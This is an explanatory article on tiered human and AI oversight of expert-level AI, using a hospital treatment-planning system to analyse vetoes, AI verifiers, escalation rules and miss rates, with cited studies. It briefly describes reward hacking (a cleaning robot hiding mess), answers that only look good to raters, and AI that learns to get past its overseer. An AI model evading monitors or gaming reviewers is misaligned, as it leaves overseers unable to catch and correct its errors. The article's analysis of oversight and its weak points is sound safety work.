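# Tiered human oversight of AI systems at and above expert level, and where each tier fails

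## What changes when an AI knows more than the person overseeing it?

Human oversight of an AI system means that an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, examines what the system produces or does and has the means to correct it. Organisations often arrange oversight in tiers, which are levels of checking that each have their own overseer, information and powers. For example, a hospital might use three tiers to oversee an AI that reads each patient's record and proposes a treatment plan. A second program might screen every plan, a physician might sign each one, and a committee might review the hard cases once a week.

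Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece of July 2026, points out that the Act largely assumes a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. That assumption is natural in a hospital without AI, where a senior doctor checks a junior one. It becomes doubtful once an AI's plans are better than those the physician would have written herself.

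"Oversight" also has a narrower meaning in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), which separates it from control. Control acts before or during the system's work to prevent failures. A dose limit built into an infusion pump is a control, and so is a person who must approve an order before it goes out. Oversight is part of policy and governance, or happens after the event, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people a reason to avoid the next one. A weekly audit of past prescriptions is oversight in this sense. Oversight can prevent harm only through a control, so an auditor who spots a dangerous plan needs some way to stop it. The same person can count as either, depending on how management defines the system. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the machine, or is a control inside a larger system that includes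 the machine. Most writers on AI safety call both "oversight", and a working tier usually includes both an examination and the power to act on the result.

### Three kinds of tier

The oldest arrangement is the expert veto, a qualified person's power to block an output or action before it takes effect. In a hospital, for example, a physician can read a treatment plan and refuse to sign it. The veto's value depends on whether she can tell a bad plan from a good one and has time to check.

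Joint review combines human and AI judgements, or has an AI assist the human reviewer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI, trained to find flaws, can point to a few lines, and a lawyer can quickly judge whether they contain a flaw. The physician could work the same way, with a second model listing the weak points of each plan. In debate, a more elaborate version, two AIs argue before a human judge.

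An AI verifier is an AI system that checks another's work without a person reading each case. In the hospital, a model compares every plan with the patient's record and holds back the ones it rates as dangerous. The main argument for this tier is volume. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans cannot approve every action once AI agents carry out long, complex chains of them. The document recommends human decisions at chosen points, along with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. An AI verifier can read everything, but someone then needs grounds for trusting it.

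### Scalable and amplified oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. The designers want a result that would please the user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from visible dirt alone can score well by covering the mess. The paper uses "scalable oversight" (its abstract says "scalable supervision") to mean getting good behaviour from a small number of trustworthy but time-consuming evaluations. One proposed remedy is to show the robot its true reward only some of the time and let it learn which quick signals predict that reward, and under what conditions.

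The user in that story can always settle the matter by looking for long enough. By 2022, the term "scalable oversight" had come to refer to a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) uses it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, in which case extra hours of inspection may achieve nothing.

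Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight". Its target is for a human's feedback on an output of a superhuman system to be as good as it would be if that human understood all the system's reasons for the output and could reflect on the decision without limit. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses both "amplified" and "scalable" oversight to mean using AI to extend human judgement, and there is little reason to distinguish them. Practice falls far short of the target, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

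The knowledge gap matters in training as well as in use, because developers shape models with human ratings of their answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that if raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, their ratings can reward misleading or flattering answers.

### Below, near and above expert level

A physician overseeing a weaker AI can easily check its plan by writing her own and comparing the two. Where they differ, hers is usually right. When the AI is about as good as she is, a difference is still a good reason to look again, but it is little help in working out which of them is wrong.

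When the AI is above expert level, a physician's disagreement with its plan becomes weaker evidence that the plan is wrong. Suppose the AI picks the right drug in 95 cases out of 100 and the physician in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then only the AI is right in 19 cases, only the physician is right in 4, and both are wrong in 1. If she blocks every plan that differs from her own, she stops 19 good plans to stop 4 or 5 bad ones. That can still be sensible if the bad plans kill people and the good ones are only slightly better than hers.

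These regimes apply to tasks, so a single system can be in all of them at once. The best-known case of AI passing an expert baseline is on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored 34%, with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question on average, while people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 96.0% for its new model.

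OpenAI ran the test itself, and the model's 96.0% is for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Diamond keeps only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the experts' 65% on the full set is the wrong baseline. Those annotators' score on Diamond, which is 100% by construction, is no fairer. OpenAI has elsewhere used an expert baseline of 70%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives 74% for the full set after discounting errors that the experts themselves identified. The model probably does outperform a typical specialist, but it is hard to determine by how much.

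The same model scores far lower on other tests. OpenAI reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science test. It gives no expert score for either, so these results do not prove that specialists would do better, but they do show that a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another. Clear evidence of a human lead comes instead from robots, which succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Margondai and colleagues.

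Whether AI or human experts do better can also depend on the length of the task. Margondai and colleagues describe a comparison on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research work, in which the top AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those were earlier agents, and the point at which humans overtake them has very likely moved since.

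Such boundaries move fast. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still counted ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel reasoning puzzles, among the areas of human advantage. People solved the puzzles in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, while frontier systems scored under 5% when the test was released in 2025. OpenAI's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%. Within about a year, an oversight scheme designed around the 2025 figure would have been relying on a human advantage that no longer existed.

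In a hospital, an AI might recall drug interactions better than any physician, choose between two standard therapies about as well as the physician overseeing it, and be worse than her at noticing that a patient has not understood the instructions. She signs a single plan, but her approval provides a different level of assurance for each part of it.

### When checking is easier than producing

An overseer who cannot do the work better than the AI may still be able to check it. The verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a long time but anyone can check the result in a minute or two.

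*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains why reasoning should be easier to check than to produce. It treats an argument as a path of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. The producer has to find the path, while the checker only has to confirm that each step is valid. If every step offers ten options and the path is twelve steps long, the producer has a trillion candidate paths to search, while the checker has twelve steps to check. Google DeepMind compares the difference between producing and checking to the one between the complexity classes P (roughly, problems a computer can solve quickly) and NP (roughly, problems whose solutions it can check quickly). It also notes that some problems are harder than either class, and that some AI outputs may be too difficult for a human even to evaluate.

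*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared models' ability to solve difficult, open-ended mathematics problems with their ability to check their own solutions. Three models wrote solutions, human annotators marked each step right or wrong, and each model then judged its own steps. The models judged steps correctly more often than they produced correct ones, and the reverse was true on only a few problems. The paper takes this as grounds for optimism, since a checker might not need to be as powerful as the system it checks. But a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were right, so the result shows only that the models checked better than automatic approval would, and a useful overseer has to do much better than that.

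Some evidence suggests that verifying an answer is not always easier than generating it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions an evaluation that found no gap between the two for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, although the review does not conclude that facts have no gap in general. The result makes sense because an answer such as a date has no steps to follow, and a checker without a reference book has to know it already. The review also cites West and colleagues, who found that models' ability to generate appears to outpace their ability to verify, and Stroebl and colleagues, who showed that the assumption of easier verification is fragile when the verifier is imperfect.

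The gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it narrows or disappears for several kinds of work that matter in practice. One is any decision whose consequences come late. A physician who signs off on a therapy must forecast whether it will prevent a relapse in ten years, just as the AI did, because the evidence arrives long after she has signed. Research judgement is similar. A reviewer deciding whether a line of inquiry deserves two years of work has no quick test, and falls back on the same kind of judgement in which the AI may exceed her. Manheim and Homewood give an example from software. Automated tests can check an AI's code changes, and a formal proof can sometimes guarantee them, but a person watching the changes in real time adds little, because even the developers of a complex system often do not understand what a change will affect.

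Omissions are even harder to catch. A treatment plan can pass a line-by-line check because every line is correct, yet ignore a reaction the patient once had to a related drug. To notice the omission, the physician has to think of the reaction herself, which is part of writing the plan. The problem is worse if the system has learned to get past its overseer, because it succeeds if the overseer misses even one faulty output that looks sound.

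### Misses and false alarms

An overseer can fail by letting a faulty output through or blocking a sound one. Suppose the hospital's AI writes 1,000 plans, 100 of them faulty, and the physician reviews them all.

| | Faulty plans (100) | Sound plans (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician blocks | 80 caught | 45 false alarms |
| Physician lets through | 20 misses | 855 rightly passed |

The miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer blocks or flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a physician who blocked every output would have a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

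A low miss rate also doesn't account for plans the overseer never sees, or for faults that she reports and nobody repairs. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation when no better metric is available. Detection is one minus the miss rate, so 80% in the table. If the physician sees only half of the plans, and the hospital corrects nine in ten of the faults she finds, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, so almost two thirds of the faulty plans go uncorrected.

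Why reviewers miss failures matters as much as how many they miss. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who are merely fallible from those who lack the understanding to find a given type of failure. More review helps with fallibility. A second physician will catch some of the flawed plans that the first approved because she was tired, but adding more physicians will not catch a plan that is wrong for a reason no physician knows.

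This also affects the measurement, because someone has to know which plans are faulty to fill in the table, and in a hospital that is usually another physician. If the AI makes an error that the whole profession would overlook, the plan is counted among the 855 that the physician rightly passed, and her measured miss rate comes out too low. The plan stays misclassified unless someone follows the patient long enough to see what the treatment did.

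## How are the tiers arranged, and what sends a case to a higher one?

A hospital can tier the oversight of its treatment-planning AI in two ways. It can move the whole system to a different oversight regime when tests show that its abilities have changed. It can also sort individual cases, so that a routine plan goes out after an automatic check while a dangerous one waits for a physician. Sorting depends on escalation, which means passing a case to a higher tier under a stated rule.

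Suppose the hospital tests its AI every three months on past cases with known outcomes. While the AI scores below the physicians, they sign every plan. Once it matches them, they sign only plans that involve high-risk drugs. If it then overtakes them, there are reasons both to relax the regime and to tighten it. The AI makes fewer mistakes, so each signature prevents less harm. But the physicians are also worse at spotting the mistakes that remain, so the hospital may need an additional kind of check. The hospital can't use the test score to decide which reason should take priority.

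An oversight regime tied to a score needs frequent retesting because AI abilities change quickly. A single regime is also a bad fit for an AI that is above expert level at some parts of the job and below it at others.

Sorting cases avoids that last problem but requires a signal to sort by, usually the harm a wrong output could do, the lower tier's confidence in its own judgement, or disagreement between two overseers. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, uses harm, sorting an AI agent's actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent may take alone, those it must notify someone about and those that need approval. An automated first review removes actions that break policy before a human reviewer sees them.

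People don't always agree on how risky an action is. *Agentic Accountability* applied a tiered scheme to 177 incidents from an April 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database. Agreement on the tier among the database's three annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A router's task is probably harder, because it has to classify an action before it happens, while the annotators were classifying past incidents.

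### Levels of automation, and who is in the loop

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, long before current AI. The levels range from 1, where the human does everything, to 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The middle levels matter most for oversight. In the version later researchers commonly use, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards.

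Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the overseer is busy. If a physician never opens a plan, it does not go ahead at level 5, but it does at level 6.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in 2000. They divided automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each function its own level. The hospital's AI might collect and summarise the patient's record on its own, propose a therapy for approval, and have no power to administer a drug. The physician then has full authority over the therapy, but she may be judging it from the AI's summary. If the summary leaves out an old allergy, she is unlikely to veto a drug that could trigger it.

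Writers on AI governance usually use a coarser vocabulary. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, define three terms, following EU guidelines from 2019, and match them to levels of risk:

- **Human-in-the-loop** means that people take an active part in the system's decisions. The paper recommends it for high and medium risk, for example when an AI selects participants for a clinical trial and a researcher reviews the selection.
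- **Human-on-the-loop** means that the system works independently while people monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. The paper recommends it for low risk. Its example is an AI that processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags the ones it can't handle.
- **Human-in-command** means that people keep ultimate authority over the system, including its objectives.

In-the-loop oversight corresponds roughly to level 5 on the older scale, and on-the-loop oversight to levels 6 and 7. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes an in-the-loop arrangement. A medical AI took histories from actors playing patients, then a physician read the transcript and notes, edited the draft message to the patient and decided whether to approve it.

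Being in command is harder to place among the tiers. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe it as accountability at the governance level, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions, which is ordinary in-the-loop review. The term is more useful for whoever chooses the level of automation, which in the hospital would be the committee that decides when physicians may stop signing every plan.

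### Tiered Agentic Oversight, step by step

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for sorting cases, modelled on how a nurse refers a patient to a physician and a physician to a specialist. Nearly all of its overseers are AI agents, meaning language models with assigned roles. One of the paper's examples begins with a physician asking for a 50-word text message to apologise to a 21-year-old woman for prescribing her the wrong medication. She has a pacemaker and is on home dialysis.

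An agent called the recruiter reads the case and lists the experts needed, in this example a pharmacist, an internal medicine physician and an expert in ethics or risk management. A router then assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 screens for obvious risks, Tier 2 reviews the case in depth, and Tier 3 settles complex or critical cases. The experiments allowed at most three agents in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and one in Tier 3.

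Each agent returns a risk rating (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence score between 0 and 1 for that rating, its written reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag that recommends escalation. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case and agree on a joint flag. The rule for moving up is then:

*escalate if (any agent raises a flag, or the tier's joint flag is yes) and the next tier accepts*

This rule sets no threshold for confidence or disagreement. An agent with a confidence of 0.4 sends a case up only if it also raises its flag, and a dispute within a tier matters only if it leads someone to raise one.

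The rule also lets the upper tier refuse a case. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the escalations from Tier 1, and Tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those from Tier 2. A refused case returns with feedback and, in the published algorithm, goes no higher. The router also fixes the choice of agents at the start, so if it put none in Tier 3, a case flagged in Tier 2 can't be escalated.

Another agent then reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the final assessment. In the example, the lower tiers rated the risk as high, and this agent rated it as critical. It recommended investigating the error immediately, reporting it to regulators and consulting lawyers.

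The system can also ask for a human clinician. Kim and colleagues found that its agents tended to be more confident when it requested one than when it did not. Confidence scores above 0.90 came mostly from cases that the agents rated as high or critical risk. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and see it as a sign of sophisticated judgement. A simpler explanation is that the score measures confidence in the risk rating, and an agent that is sure a case is dangerous has a good reason to call someone. The worry is an agent that is equally sure a dangerous case is safe, because nothing in its output would prompt a call.

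### How much the tiers helped

Kim and colleagues compared their scheme with ten alternatives on five benchmarks, including single models, majority votes and debates between models. These are the results when every method ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Benchmark | What it scores | Best alternative | Tiered scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Replies to unethical medical requests, from 1 to 5 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
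| Red teaming | Share of appropriate replies to risky clinical prompts | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | Choices that match a stated ethical principle | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Share of attacks combining text and images that fail | 89.2% | 90.3% |

The paper's largest gain, which its abstract gives as 8.2%, is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, from 50.1% to 58.3%, on the red-teaming benchmark with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the other gains are small. On every benchmark in the table, the scheme's error margin overlaps with that of a runner-up, and the paper reports no significance tests. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scheme cost about six times as much per case as a single model without examples and took about five times as long.

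I am more worried that the benchmarks score only the system's own answers to medical prompts and questions. None of them tests how many sound and how many faulty outputs from another AI the scheme blocks, so the results contain no miss rate or false alarm rate. They are evidence that several agents in tiers can answer somewhat more safely than one, but they don't show whether the tiers would catch a bad treatment plan.

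The ablations, which remove or rearrange parts of the scheme, are more informative about how to build one. Performance on MedSafetyBench fell most when the researchers removed all the Tier 1 agents, less when they removed Tier 2 and least when they removed Tier 3. The paper concludes that the first tier is the critical filter. That may be right, but Tier 1 has three agents and Tier 3 has only one, so the larger drop may partly reflect the number of agents removed. It is also unclear how to read the scores, because the paper describes them as a measure of harmfulness, where lower is safer, while its tables treat the highest score as the best.

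Another experiment varied which tier had the strongest models. Placing them in the lowest tier, with weaker ones above, was nearly as safe as using the strongest model everywhere, and cheaper. Placing the weakest models at the bottom was worse. This reverses the usual hierarchy, in which the least experienced person sees the patient first. The result makes sense if the first tier determines what reaches the others. It may also reflect how the system was built. Its specialists are probably general-purpose models with different instructions, as the authors acknowledge, so when every tier uses the same model, the "specialist" in Tier 3 has no more medical knowledge than the "nurse" in Tier 1.

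Six doctors also took part in a small study of 20 triage scenarios. Each doctor made their own decision, then reviewed and commented on the system's reasoning and recommendation. The system alone was right in 8 of the 20 cases (40%), and the doctors' own decisions were right 51.8% of the time on average. With the doctors' feedback, the system was right in 12 cases (60%), and none of its correct answers became wrong.

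That is a gain from 40% to 60%, but the feedback corrected only 4 of the system's 12 errors. The doctors reviewed every scenario, so the escalation rule can't explain the 8 remaining errors. The doctors agreed moderately on whether a case had needed human oversight (a reliability of 0.61, where 1 is perfect), but not at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10).

### Tiers that differ in their powers

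In Tiered Agentic Oversight, every tier reviews the same case to answer much the same question. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a human arrangement in which the tiers have different jobs. It separates a task layer, where people and an AI do the work, from an oversight layer that monitors it, and divides oversight into at least three layers.

Their main example is an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. Systemic oversight tracks results over days or weeks, so that a developer can retrain the AI if its accuracy is drifting. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

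Each layer runs the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. An overseer who finds a risk she can't deal with herself flags it to another layer. A radiologist, for example, can overrule one false alarm but can't retrain the model that keeps producing them. Escalation in this framework therefore takes a problem to a layer with different powers, whereas in Kim and colleagues' scheme it adds another opinion.

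Gaube and colleagues also set out what an overseer needs at any layer. To monitor well, she must have the relevant information, notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. These conditions help explain why a tier fails. If a radiologist misses a bleed because the software never displayed the relevant slice of the scan, neither more training nor the power to overrule the AI will help her.

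The group turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The paper does not measure whether organisations that use the template catch more errors, so for now the template's value is in finding gaps in a design.

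### The cap on what a higher tier can catch

A higher tier can catch an error only if the case reaches it. Suppose the hospital's AI writes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are faulty. An AI verifier screens them all and escalates 250 to the physicians, including 70 of the faulty ones. The other 750 go straight to the wards.

| | Plans | Faulty plans | Caught if physicians find 90% | Caught if physicians find all |
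|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 250 | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Not escalated | 750 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme catches 63% of the errors, although the physicians catch 90% of those they see. Perfect reviewers would raise the total only to 70%. In general, the share of errors caught is *E × C*, where *E* is the share of all errors that are in escalated cases and *C* is the share of those that the top tier catches, so the total can't exceed *E* however good the top tier is.

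The formula also shows which improvement would catch more faults. Perfecting the physicians would catch 7 more faulty plans, while raising *E* from 70% to 80%, with the physicians still at 90%, would catch 9 more. As long as *E* is lower than *C*, adding a percentage point to *E* catches more faults than adding one to *C*. This supports putting a strong model in the lowest tier, as the ablation by Kim and colleagues suggests. Letting an upper tier refuse cases can reduce the number of faults caught. If the physicians sent back escalated plans containing 10 of the 70 faults without reviewing them, the total caught would drop to 54.

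The cap matters most when the lower tier is confidently wrong, because an unsure verifier can still pass the plan on. Suppose the verifier lacks the information that a new drug interacts with an old one. It finds nothing wrong with the plan, rates the risk as low, reports a confidence of 0.97 and raises no flag. A physician who knows about the interaction would have stopped the plan, but she never sees it. Sorting by risk doesn't help if the verifier supplies the risk rating, because the same missing information produces both the wrong verdict and the wrong rating.

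Better models may lower the cap while making the hospital safer. Suppose that 70 of the 100 errors come with low confidence, so the verifier escalates them, and 30 come with high confidence. An improved system might eliminate 60 of the uncertain errors but only 5 of the confident ones. Patients would be better off, since unescalated errors would fall from 30 to 25. But only 10 of the remaining 35 errors would reach a physician, so the cap would fall from 70% to 29%. These numbers are invented, and real systems may improve in a different pattern, but a falling error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the upper tier is catching a larger share of the remaining errors.

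Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by adding agents biased towards low-risk ratings and against escalation. Safety scores fell as the share of these agents rose, but stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. Because one flag is enough to trigger an escalation, a single sound agent can still send a case to the next tier, provided that tier accepts it. This protection disappears if all the agents in a tier have the same blind spot, and Kim and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may make correlated errors.

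A hospital can fix some triggers in advance so that escalation doesn't depend entirely on the verifier's judgement. For example, it could require a physician to sign every chemotherapy plan, whatever the verifier's rating. AWS similarly advises requiring approval for actions with serious or irreversible effects. Such a rule catches confident errors only within the chosen category.

The hospital could also send a random sample of the unescalated plans to a physician. In the example, a sample of 75 would contain about 3 faulty plans on average. That is too few to raise the catch rate much, but the hospital could use the results to estimate how many errors its escalation rule misses. One sample could easily contain one faulty plan or six, so a reliable estimate would take several samples, and it would include only the faults the physician could recognise.

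## What does an expert's veto guarantee?

If a plan can't take effect until a physician signs it, a veto guarantees that nothing happens to the patient without the physician's consent. She can refuse to sign for any reason, including a doubt she can't put into words. This guarantee holds however capable the AI is, as long as it has no other way to act.

But the physician's consent doesn't guarantee that a plan is sound, because she may not recognize its faults. Blocking a plan doesn't give her a better one. If she refuses a chemotherapy schedule, the patient still has cancer, and someone has to write another schedule, which may be worse. A veto also doesn't alert her to anything the AI left out.

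### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if she meets four conditions.

The expert needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button. For an AI that assesses university applications, it might be enough that staff can disregard its recommendation. The expert has no causal power if the stop button is broken or everyone else ignores her veto.

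The expert needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about her situation to achieve her purpose. She has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it, but her knowledge can have gaps.

Self-control means she can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

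Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues think that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, a physician who can't understand a plan isn't fully responsible for it, even though she signed it.

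A veto gives the physician only causal power, the ability to block the AI's plan. As the AI becomes more skilled than she is, she keeps that power but loses epistemic access, because she can no longer tell whether an unfamiliar plan is a mistake or better than hers. She may still be able to veto a lethal dose long after she can no longer judge which of two therapies is better.

The other conditions may weaken too. Rare faults make it harder to stay attentive, and overruling a system with a better record than one's own takes some courage. The conditions can also affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These findings concern participants' feelings rather than their measured knowledge, but an overseer who thinks her decision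 makes no difference has little reason to study the case.

### The price of a veto

Suppose an AI makes the wrong decision in 20 of 1,000 cases. An expert reviews them all and blocks 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. She therefore blocks 12 wrong decisions (60% of 20) and 49 right ones (5% of 980), so about four out of five of her vetoes stop a good decision. Her vetoes do more good than harm only if blocking a wrong decision prevents, on average, more than about four times the harm that blocking a right one causes (49/12 ≈ 4.1).

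In general, a veto pays if

*B / C > (1 − p) × f / (p × h)*

where *B* is the benefit of blocking a wrong output, *C* is the cost of blocking a right one, *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong outputs the expert blocks and *f* is her false alarm rate. A better AI has a lower *p*, which raises the bar even if the expert is as good as before.

| AI | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Justified vetoes | Unjustified vetoes | Good decisions lost per error averted |
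|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12 | 49 | 4 |
| Stronger, expert still catches 60% of errors | 5 | 3 | 50 | 17 |
| Stronger, expert catches 20% of errors | 5 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The last row is probably closer to what happens when an AI surpasses the expert, because the errors she could easily spot are likely to be among the first to disappear. To get back to blocking only four good decisions per error caught, while catching 60% of the stronger AI's errors, she would have to cut her false alarm rate from 5% to about 1.2%. That rate may well rise instead, because more of the AI's good plans will look strange to her.

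The harm from blocking a good decision depends on what happens next. Suppose the physician replaces every plan she blocks with her own. She replaces the 12 faulty plans with 8 sound ones and 4 faulty ones, and the 49 sound plans with 35 sound ones and 14 faulty ones. Her vetoes have removed 8 errors and added 14, so the hospital ends up with 26 faulty plans instead of 20.

If a colleague instead reviews each veto within an hour and reinstates most of the sound plans, an unjustified veto usually just delays a plan by up to an hour. That delay matters little when the plan is to start a new blood pressure drug, but it can seriously harm a patient with sepsis. A veto is therefore most valuable for actions that are hard to reverse and can safely wait, such as deleting a hospital's records.

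### Experts who let errors through

The 60% in the example is invented, but a trial with heart sounds produced a similar figure. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

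The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a physician who answered incorrectly had accepted the faulty advice. The physicians therefore let through 42% of the faulty recommendations. This was an easy setting for a veto in one respect, because rejecting the wrong answer left only the right one.

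Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to keep people thinking for themselves. In the last block, this group was right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the recommendation first, although the researchers had expected the technique to help. The cognitive forcing group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate across the blocks, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the group's final answers, so some physicians must have changed right answers to wrong ones.

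Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy made the physicians doubt themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the system. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed.

These numbers may not apply directly to hospitals. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, and nobody had access to the patient or other test results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the wrong advice alone. The trial also tested an AI that broke down, which is a different problem from an AI that surpasses its overseer.

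Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because the results held after the researchers controlled for it. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar problem among radiologists reading mammograms, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists were given suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience reduced the problem a lot but didn't eliminate it.

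An overseer can also fail when the right answer is in front of her. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers the work had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and for others it had one and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked what mark the teacher would give.

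A teacher who left the proposed mark unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. That distance was about 14% larger under the AI label, or 22% larger in the paper's regression, which adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

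The AI label had a modest effect, and only in one direction. I think it is more worrying that teachers in every group were off by well over a point on average, even though they could have found the fair mark by counting the correct answers. Some may have disagreed with the scoring or hurried through a survey that offered only a €0.50 donation to charity. Still, giving an overseer better information may not be enough if she is reluctant to change the mark she is given.

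Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as competent. That explanation is doubtful because the teachers answered questions about competence after choosing a mark, and they rated human graders as more able than AI ones.

Overseers may also go along with an AI because overruling it is riskier for them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with the recommendation changing how risky a decision is for the judge, for example because she can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

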